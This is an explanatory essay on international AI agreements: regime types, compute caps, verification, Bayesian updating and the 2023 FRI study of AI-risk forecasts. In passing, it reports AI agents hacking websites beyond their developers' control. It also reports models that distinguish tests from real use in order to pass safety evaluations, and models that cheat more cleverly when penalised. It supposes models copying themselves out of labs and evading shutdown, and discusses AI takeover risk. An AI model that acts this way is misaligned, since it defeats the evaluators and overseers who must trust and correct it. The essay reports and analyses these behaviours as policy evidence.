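# What evidence would change minds about international AI agreements

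## What an international AI regime is and what the case for one depends on

An international AI regime is a set of rules on artificial intelligence that states agree to, together with the bodies and procedures that carry them out. Two governments that promise to warn each other about AI accidents have a small regime. A treaty that banned its members from building certain systems, and sent inspectors to check, would be a very large one. Most of the current debate is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Much of that debate goes wrong because one person is criticizing a treaty with inspections while the other is defending an agreement to share warnings.

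### From conversation to prohibition

The most limited form of cooperation between states is sharing information. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue that the White House described as a way "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

An incident hotline requires slightly more, because someone has to answer it. The same summit produced a promise to set one up. The clearest use for it involves AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks online with little human involvement. If agents from an American laboratory broke into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, the US government would need a way to assure the Chinese government that this was not a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is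 unclear how either government would do that. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement's text defines an incident, for example whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line.

States that adopt shared testing standards begin to require something of developers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a version of this at a summit in Barbados in November 2026. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that he wants member states to agree on a framework within a year and suggested they start from common safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. Developers could still build what they liked, but they would have to run agreed tests on it and perhaps show outsiders the results.

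The stronger regimes regulate how companies make AI, so describing them requires some technical terms. An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what it does with any input. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The model processes huge amounts of data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Compute is the processing power this takes, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. AI chips are processors that specialise in this arithmetic, and Nvidia's H100 is a common unit of comparison. Frontier developers run many thousands of these chips in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power and cooling. The finished weights are a file, so anyone who obtains a copy and has enough chips to run it can use the model without paying for the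 training. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend.

A verified limit is a restriction on developing or using frontier AI, with a way for other parties to check compliance. Miotti (2023) drafted one based on compute in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would prohibit any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, for instance by requiring outside audits. Each state would report the locations of its large concentrations of advanced chips and negotiate a protocol for letting in independent evaluators. Miotti treats compute as an imperfect proxy for what a system can do, so the parties would review the thresholds at least once a year.

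The strictest proposals would ban superintelligence, AI that surpasses people across nearly all intellectual work. The most detailed is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to end in human extinction. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce superintelligence, so the draft also restricts training that might come close. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need prior notice, and the treaty's agency may refuse them. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility under international monitoring. Miotti's draft also outlaws human-level AI. In practice, compute caps and bans go together,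 because inspectors would have little to check under a ban without a measurable limit.

The legal form of an agreement is a poor guide to its strength. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty with 21 signatories, including every member of the G7, according to a Council of Europe leaflet. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit what a company may train. It was not in force in September 2026, when it had one of the five ratifications it needs, according to Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The article summarises an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention expressive hard law, meaning that governments get credit for signing before they take on the work. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, still see a use for framework conventions, which set broad duties first and leave the details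 to later protocols. They want an AI framework convention to include specific obligations from the start wherever states already agree, because many earlier framework conventions proved ineffective.

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their systems for regulators, as Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* describes, but it is one bloc's law and sets conditions for operating in that bloc's market.

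### Six claims behind a verified limit

Someone who wants a verified limit on frontier AI has to believe roughly the following.

1. Unrestrained development is dangerous enough to justify one.
2. Other parties could detect breaches.
3. Rival states would reciprocate.
4. The body in charge would be competent, and nobody would abuse its powers.
5. Few enough actors can reach the frontier for the rules to cover them.
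6. The gains that the world gives up are tolerable.

The first claim, that the danger is great enough to justify a limit, depends on how burdensome the limit would be. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times. That is decent evidence that agents can escape their developers' control, but much weaker evidence that more capable agents would cause a catastrophe, and a halt to frontier training needs a danger on that scale to justify it. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) reject the fear of catastrophe, citing research that found AI unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, though they were writing in January 2025, before the OpenAI episode. The danger must also come from the systems that the limit covers. If small models on ordinary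 hardware turned out to be the main hazard, a cap on the largest training runs would do little to reduce it.

MIRI's draft would let a government keep clusters of up to 16 H100s out of inspectors' sight. By the draft's figures, sixteen of those chips perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years at full speed, and longer in practice. A government that wanted to cheat quickly would therefore need a much bigger installation, which is harder to hide. Retraining an existing model leaves a thinner margin, because the same chips would reach the 10²³ FLOP ceiling in about 73 days. McBride and Thierer doubt that monitoring hardware would be enough. They note that nuclear weapons often need scarce or bulky components, whereas checking an AI rule would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which they think states and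 companies are very unlikely to grant. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on frontier development. Trials of verification methods would do more to settle this disagreement than either opinion.

If American companies stopped at the ceiling and Chinese companies carried on, the limit would move the danger abroad and give China the lead. McBride and Thierer expect illiberal states to carry on like this, and mention that China declined to sign even a non-binding blueprint on military AI. That example is now slightly dated. In November 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China has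 reasons for doubt too. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that at the same gathering in Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI risks, while Trump declared that the United States opposed any globalist regulation of the technology.

The fourth claim requires a great deal of an actual agency, as MIRI's draft shows. Under the draft, a new international body would receive the training code for every notified run, get supervised access to the data, obtain copies of the model on request and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour. A run would count as approved if the body did not respond within 30 days, but the body could extend its review repeatedly, subject to appeal. In urgent cases its director could change the compute thresholds at once, and the change would stand for 30 days before a council of 15 states had to confirm it. The staff would have to tell dangerous runs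 from harmless ones, keep commercial and military secrets, and resist using delays to harm one country's firms. McBride and Thierer worry about another kind of abuse, in which foreign governments press the United States to surrender speech protections that its constitution guarantees. This could happen because rules on what AI may do are partly rules on what it may say. Better detection makes all these concerns more pressing, because an abusive agency would exploit the same access that exposes cheats.

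Guterres said in Barbados that two countries and a limited number of companies hold the capacity to weaponise AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He meant this as a warning, but it would also make a treaty easier to negotiate, because few parties would have to agree. McBride and Thierer grant that state-of-the-art training is too expensive for many countries and companies, but add that this is changing rapidly. Miotti's draft concedes that better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improved a hundredfold, a capability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²², which the sixteen unmonitored chips could manage in about a week. The parties could lower the threshold to match, but each cut would bring more laboratories and universities under the rules. Theft or publication of a model's weights would spread its capabilities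 even faster.

One drawback is that a company wanting to train a medical model above MIRI's ceiling would need an exemption approved by two-thirds of the council. The draft names medical technology and self-driving vehicles as candidates for exemption, so MIRI evidently expects the ceiling to restrict some useful work. McBride and Thierer count health care, science, public administration and defence among the benefits at stake, and stress that the United States, as the leader, has the most to lose. Many people who would tolerate a two-year pause would refuse a thirty-year one, and neither MIRI's draft nor Miotti's sets an end date. Miotti's allows the future agency to lift the moratorium once it has compelling evidence that developers can build such systems safely.

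### Why weaker regimes need fewer of the claims

Most of these claims matter only if the regime includes a ceiling. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each kind of regime depends on each claim.

| Regime | Danger | Detection | Reciprocity | Sound body | Few actors | Tolerable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | a little | no | a little | no | no | no |
| Incident hotline | a little | no | a little | no | no | no |
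| Shared testing standards | some | some | some | yes | a little | a little |
| Verified limit | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ban on superintelligence | yes, in its strongest form | yes | yes | yes | yes, for as long as the ban lasts | yes |

A hotline sets no limit that anyone could secretly exceed, and a state loses almost nothing if the other side never answers. It may even be most useful between governments that distrust each other. Testing standards are more demanding, since someone has to design competent tests, and firms that take them lose time to rivals that don't. But a state could still learn something about its own companies' models by adopting good tests alone, while it would gain much less by capping only its own companies.

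The case for a regime needs all six claims to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%. This calculation is too pessimistic, partly because the claims support each other. States are more likely to reciprocate when they can see that others are complying, and violations are easier to detect when there are few developers. The claims are also matters of degree. Someone who sees a serious chance of human extinction will accept a regime that misses some violations, is expensive and is sometimes unfair. Someone who mainly expects more fraud and hacking will want the other five claims to be very well established before supporting one.

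### Who disputes what

- MIRI and others who want a prohibition soon accept all six claims, and think the situation so far out of hand that they advise against smaller first steps.
- Others want the brakes fitted before anyone decides to press them: more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies, Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reports, have asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if risks outpace human oversight, which leaves the question of danger partly for events to answer.
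- Guterres and those who favour common standards through the UN can stay neutral on most of the list, since he presents the aim as keeping up with the technology and not as stopping innovation.
- Advocates of American leadership such as McBride and Thierer dispute all six to some degree, detection and reciprocity most firmly.
- Some analysts doubt the politics above all, among them Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who in The Straits Times calls an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.
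- Those who fear a global authority's power more than its failure reject the fourth claim, and Trump's vow in Shenzhen to allow nothing that could control or restrain the technology, which Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports, appeals to them as well as to people who worry about lost gains.

The same evidence can move two sceptics in opposite directions. A convincing trial of verification should reassure someone who objects that rivals would cheat undetected, but it would alarm someone who fears the inspectors, because it would show that an agency could see into every data centre.

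## Deciding in advance what an observation would show

If inspectors announce that they found a hidden training run during a trial, supporters of a verified limit will say they expected this, and sceptics will reply that the organisers hid the run badly. Once people know a result, they can almost always fit it into the view they already had. This is harder if they wrote down beforehand how likely they thought that result was.

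The procedure is short:

1. Name a claim that is definite enough to be false.
2. Estimate how likely the observation is if the claim is true, and how likely it is if the claim is false.
3. Write down both numbers before the event.
4. When the event happens, or the deadline passes without it, update.

The likelihood ratio is the first of those two numbers divided by the second. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

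new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false.

### A worked update

Someone might think there is a 30% chance that inspectors could detect a forbidden training run under realistic conditions. Her odds are then 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If they could, she gives them a 60% chance of finding the run in a trial, because even good methods often fail at first. If they couldn't, she gives them 20%, because the organisers might choose an easy hiding place. Finding the run is three times as likely in the first case as in the second, a likelihood ratio of 3, so a find would raise her odds to about 1.29, or a probability of 56%. A miss has a 40% chance in the first case and 80% in the second, so it would halve her odds and lower her probability to about 18%.

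Suppose she hears only that the organisers have declared the trial a success. She expected that with 90% probability if the method works and 80% if it doesn't, since organisers like to report success. The ratio is 1.125, so her 30% rises to only about 33%. Both sides expected a lot of AI news, so it gives neither much reason to change their minds. An admission of failure would have been much stronger evidence. She gave that a 10% probability if the method works and 20% if it doesn't, so it would lower her 30% to 18%, just as a missed run would.

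Before the trial, she thinks there is a 32% chance that the inspectors find the run. If she weights her two possible later estimates, 56% and 18%, by the chances of reaching each, she gets 30%, her starting estimate. The weighted average always equals the starting estimate, so anyone who would become more confident after one result has to become less confident after the other. Someone who says that an AI disaster would prove the danger, while a quiet decade would prove nothing, is making a mistake. If disasters are rare even in a dangerous world, a quiet decade should still lower that person's confidence in the danger, but only slightly.

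Multiplying the likelihood ratios from several observations is valid only if the observations are independent, given the claim. Three trials by one laboratory with the same equipment provide little more evidence than one trial.

A reasonable objection is that nobody knows these numbers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance and only partly from randomness, so a single probability may be the wrong tool. Its example is a die with one face that certainly has a star and three more that might, so the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. A likelihood ratio can also be given as a range. If the woman in the example thinks her ratio is between 1.5 and 6, a successful trial should bring her estimate to between 39% and 72%. If her range had included 1,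 she would have learned before the trial that she did not know which way a success should move her estimate.

### Why one event can move two people apart

Suppose Anna and Ben each see a 30% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and evaluators then catch an AI model trying to copy itself out of a laboratory. Anna thinks such behaviour is more common in worlds where AI is hard to control, so she had given this event a 40% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if not. She moves up to 46%. Ben thinks models will misbehave in any case, and that what matters is whether anyone notices in time. He expects evaluators to catch the model more often in worlds that end well, so he had given the event a 20% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if not. He moves down to 18%. Neither has made an error, but they disagree about what else is likely to be true when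 evaluators catch a model.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann: rational people with identical priors must reach the same probability if they have common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality. The paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. Anna and Ben share a prior on the headline claim but not on how evaluations relate to catastrophe, so the theorem doesn't rule out their disagreement. Writing the numbers down would at least show them that they should argue about how evaluations relate to catastrophe.

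### The 2023 experiment on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies prediction, tried something like this in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on what data would shift each side's views. The institute released the findings in March 2024, with a summary titled *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*.

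The study had 22 participants, split evenly between a sceptical group and a concerned group. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (generalists with unusually good forecasting records) and two domain experts. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse without recovery. The sceptics doubted that AI would cause one by 2100, which is a different question from whether a treaty would work.

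At the start, the median sceptic gave such a catastrophe a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Debate contributed little even to the small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk that spring.

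The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are factual questions whose answers would change someone's conclusion. They then forecast the most promising ones. The table gives the median answers to six of them, with the concerned group first in each cell. Each median may come from a different person, so the rows do not always add up exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
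|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| AI kills large numbers of people in two events, the second worse than the first | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | 23.4% / 0.10% |
| A well-funded AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% / 15% | 17% / 0.10% | 22.2% / 0.12% |
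| States enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | 21.8% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages 4% or more | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% |

The question about evaluators would narrow the gap between the groups most, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.20% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink their gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Their forecasts imply likelihood ratios of only about 1.1 for the sceptic and 1.5 for the concerned participant. If evaluators did find these abilities, the two would end up further apart, because the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% while the sceptic barely moved. The expected narrowing comes from the case where nobody has found them by 2030.

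The median sceptic, by contrast, would treat the same finding as strong evidence, since moving from 0.1% to 1% implies a ratio of about 10. Moving from 0.1% to 25% would take a ratio of more than 300, equivalent to between five and six independent observations as strong as the successful trial above. A forecast of only 1% after one alarming result therefore doesn't show that the sceptic is closed-minded.

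The groups also trusted different people. Learning the answer to the question in the second row of the table would change the concerned group's view more than almost anything else, but the median sceptic would ignore it. In expectation, the answer would widen the gap between the groups. Members of the same group also disagreed on some questions. Ten participants said a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was near.

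Participants made these forecasts when GPT-4 had just come out, and the question about evaluators stays open until the end of 2030. The AI agents that hacked into websites in 2026 are relevant to that question but don't settle it, because an agent that can break into a site may not be able to survive an attempt to shut it down.

The closest thing to a follow-up concerns FRI's earlier 2022 tournament, which had found a similar divide. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, a check in September 2025 found that experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then happened. Judging by the sceptics' answers in 2023, this should not change their minds much, because most of the questions about AI capabilities hardly affected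 their estimates of catastrophe. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method FRI has tested for finding better questions.

It is unclear how much persuasion anyone should have expected. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with opponents in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

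People who disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is may disagree less about policy. One participant thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity deserved the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### How long to wait for evidence

Governments have to decide when to act as well as what to believe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

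Some of the evidence is also getting harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If a harmless model passes a safety test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time, a pass favours harmlessness by 4.5 to 1. If the dangerous model learns to recognise the test and passes 80% of the time, a pass favours harmlessness by only 1.1 to 1.

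How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the woman who gave detection a 30% chance thinks that rejecting a workable limit would be four times as bad as signing an unworkable one, she should sign whenever her probability is above 20%. She would sign today, and a successful trial would only raise her probability to 56%, so only a failure could change her decision. Someone who also starts at 30% but thinks the two mistakes are equally bad needs more than 50%, so only a success could change his decision. Much of the disagreement over whether there is "enough evidence" is about where this threshold should be.

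*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof systematically favours inaction, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and many researchers have taken money from the industry that regulation would affect. Tobacco and fossil fuel interests called for more research for decades as a way to delay rules.

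They also point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the disaster of 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence against a flaw that rarely causes failure. If an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a vehicle has a flaw that destroys it in one launch out of twenty, nine safe launches should lower her estimate only to about 21%.

Their remedy depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. They concede that ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen, including registration of frontier models, incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. They respond to the worry that such rules lead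 to heavier ones by saying this would happen only if the resulting information persuaded policymakers.

The people Casper and colleagues criticise have a good reply. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues quote, ask for a high standard of evidence for highly committal policies, and their article also calls for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. The investor Martin Casado wants to know the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. This is a demand for a likelihood ratio, since a cyberattack that criminals would have carried out with ordinary software anyway is poor evidence about AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that no past data exist for calibrating estimates of catastrophe. Casper and colleagues reply that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had industry ties it did not disclose. That is a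 reason to read the article more carefully, but it does not answer the argument. The charge of bias also applies to organisations that worry about AI, since they too choose what to study.

The two camps disagree less about international agreements than their rhetoric suggests. Both would allow states to share incident reports and test results now. A cap on training compute is substantive and highly committal, so by Casper and colleagues' own distinction, ignorance may be a legitimate reason to delay it. Their argument strongly supports the weaker regimes, but a verified limit would have to be justified on other grounds.

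### Evidence and political opportunity

Some events change what governments are willing to do without giving an informed person much reason to change her mind. Suppose an AI system in a hospital gives forty patients fatal doses because of a fault that engineers had documented for years. Someone who knew about the fault expected an accident like this whether or not advanced AI threatens humanity, so her likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1. The accident might still persuade several parliaments to ratify a treaty. Estimating in advance how likely such an accident would be if the claim were true, and if it were false, separates its political effect from its value as evidence. If the two estimates were nearly equal, the accident is very weak evidence that supporters of a treaty are right, even if it gives them an opportunity to pass one.

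The FRI study shows how easily the two get mixed up. A forecaster who imagines AI killing people in two escalating disasters may also imagine the crackdown that follows. When participants spent about an hour on that question, the concerned group's median was lower if the disasters happened than if they didn't, as the table shows. In a ten-minute version, it was higher if they happened, at 37% against 23%. The sceptics' median was higher if they happened in both versions. Similarly, the drop to 9% in the row on an enforced pause is not an estimate of what a pause would achieve, because Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants were considering everything likely to be true in a world where an event happens. States might pause only because something had badly frightened them, and that would raise the forecast even if the pause itself made everyone safer.

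It helps to record separately how likely a claim is to be true and how likely governments are to accept a given regime. The political response can also be evidence, though usually for a different claim. If the United States and China both admitted inspectors after the hospital deaths, we would learn a good deal about whether rivals reciprocate but almost nothing about the danger of superintelligence. A supporter who planned to call for a treaty after any accident can still use this one to build support, but their call gives sceptics no reason to raise their estimate of the danger.

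## What supporters and sceptics say would change their minds

Unlike participants in the FRI study, almost nobody in the debate over AI treaties has written down odds in advance. Most have published a looser condition, such as a clause beginning "until" or "if" in an essay about something else. Some have published no condition, so a reader can only infer one by asking which observation would undercut their argument. The word "inferred" marks every condition derived this way.

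### Supporters of a prohibition

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scientific consensus alone would therefore not end the ban, which would remain even if every alignment researcher were satisfied but most voters still did not want superintelligence.

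Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, and their report contains a newer version of MIRI's draft treaty. Their conditions for lifting the restrictions are more technical. They would look for an alignment field that had been solving problems for years, settled agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want answers to unemployment and concentrated power. The exact list is open to debate. They think the halt could last decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, describes a halt that continues until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk.

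OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked on getting AI systems to do alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might succeed if companies were far more careful than they are today, but they doubt that early systems would be both good enough to solve alignment and safe enough to use. Repeated successes that outsiders had checked should reassure them and might persuade them to accept a shorter halt (inferred).

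Evidence that a ban on research into better algorithms can't be checked would weaken the proposed treaty without making AI any less dangerous. The treaty's proposers want to restrict this research because, by an estimate they cite, the computation needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s that a government may keep unmonitored would have to drop to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, calls checking such a ban one of the weak points of the plan. If checking proved impossible, he should lose confidence in the treaty but not in the case for wanting one (inferred).

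Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book behind much of the campaign for a ban. On its website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that a ban's success depends on what leaders believe. They concede that a country might be reckless enough to build superintelligence if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the evidence indicates that building it would be suicidal, and that leaders who understood this would sincerely keep to a treaty. A government that fully accepted the danger and built superintelligence anyway would be evidence against their view (inferred). They would presumably give up on the ban itself only if they saw a method for making a superintelligence follow its operators' intent, which they say nobody is close to having (inferred).

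In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI urges governments to act without further evidence, "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A warning shot here means an AI failure short of catastrophe that people take as a sign of worse to come. Scher explains the urgency by comparing AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see it, so she should brake before she has a clear view.

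### People who would slow down but not stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop".

That promise is clear, but it depends on a belief rather than anything an outsider could observe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong. He also repeats the writer Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei said yes, his objection would be mainly about rivals, and good evidence of reciprocity could remove it. Otherwise,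 only evidence about safety or benefits would matter much.

Amodei's conditions for going faster are more practical. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his system of checkpoints, under which a developer whose model reached a set level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before advancing or deploying it. He proposes no specific levels and would let a qualified agency, such as the US government's testing body CAISI, choose them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also wants any deal with an authoritarian government to address secret cheating, so a convincing trial of verification should make him more willing to support one (inferred).

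OpenAI published its own position on the same day. It wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would loosen them as confidence in safety techniques increases and human capabilities grow. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, roughly how well people can keep track of what a model is doing. It would set the thresholds largely by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI doesn't say what score would mark a threshold or what result would count as sufficient monitorability. It does say it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

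Paul Christiano was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In lectures in November 2026, he said the chance of an AI takeover would be about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thinks the risk is high within three years, but admits that no quantitative model or set of past cases can supply a number. He would probably slow AI development now, until the world has the security, governance and risk management to slow it later, when doing so matters. He also thinks nobody can yet rely on current fixes for models that cheat, since some models respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. A fix that kept working as models improved would reassure him (inferred).

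### Sceptics

McBride and Thierer do not say what would change their minds, and they write that global AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". If they meant this literally, no record of Chinese compliance could count as evidence. But they also quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that China, Russia and many other rivals have no plans to stop developing advanced AI, and they conclude that if this is so, the United States has to try to stay ahead. Strong evidence that China did plan to stop would remove that premise (inferred). They also expect states to cheat when security or prosperity is at stake, so they would need to see a rival keep a promise that had begun to harm its security or prosperity (inferred). They call dialogue about AI safety wise.

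Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to unfold over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they would rather make society resilient than keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think creates single points of failure and concentrates power. In slides with the same title, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, so a record benchmark score should barely change his mind. It would be much more surprising if hospitals and banks handed important decisions to new AI systems within a year or two of their invention (inferred).

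Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI radically transforms the world within a decade. The AI Futures Project, which represents that side, says in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It expects this to begin within two to ten years and to make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant. If it hadn't begun after ten years, the project would have to concede a good deal (inferred).

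*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), by Kapoor and colleagues, sets out the views the two groups share. According to an AI-generated abstract of the article, they agree that AI will keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. Both groups would have to revise their views if AI became reliable enough for safety-critical work by 2028. They also agree that governance should prevent unmonitored self-improvement, so both can support monitoring without first settling their disagreement.

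People who fear concentrated power could come to support or oppose a limit, depending on the evidence. They might accept one if inspectors could check it without one agency gaining access to every laboratory (inferred). Scher and colleagues give them another reason to accept a limit, which is that one to ten people might otherwise control a superintelligence. Evidence that a few executives were gaining such power should make these critics more likely to support a limit, while evidence that a government was using chip tracking to harass its opponents should make them less likely to (inferred).

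When Trump vowed in Shenzhen to oppose restraints on AI, he named no condition under which he would accept them. But his government has agreed to a hotline with China, so it may accept an arrangement between two governments more readily than a new global agency (inferred). Xi's request for closer coordination doesn't show what would persuade China to accept a ceiling. China might answer that question if the United States offered to cap American companies (inferred).

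The claims in the table are those behind a verified limit.

| Who | Claim concerned | Observation | Direction of change | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2025 statement | Danger | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Lift the ban | No |
| Scher and colleagues | Danger | Years of solved alignment problems and agreement that the methods work | Lift the ban | No |
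| Yudkowsky and Soares | Danger | A method that makes superintelligence follow its operators' intent (inferred) | Lift the ban | No |
| Miotti's 2023 draft | Danger | Compelling evidence that developers can build such systems safely | Lift the ban | No |
| Amodei | Danger | Anthropic comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely | Stop | No |
| OpenAI | Danger | More confidence in safety techniques, and greater human capabilities | Loosen the limits | Unclear, without a threshold |
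| Christiano | Danger, sound body | Security and governance good enough to brake later | Allow faster progress | No |
| McBride and Thierer | Reciprocity, detection | China plans to stop and opens models and data to inspectors (inferred) | Accept a limit | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Danger | Institutions hand over important decisions within a year or two (inferred) | Accept stricter rules | Not clearly |
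| Critics of concentrated power | Sound body | Inspection that gives no single agency access to everything (inferred) | Accept a limit | Not in practice |
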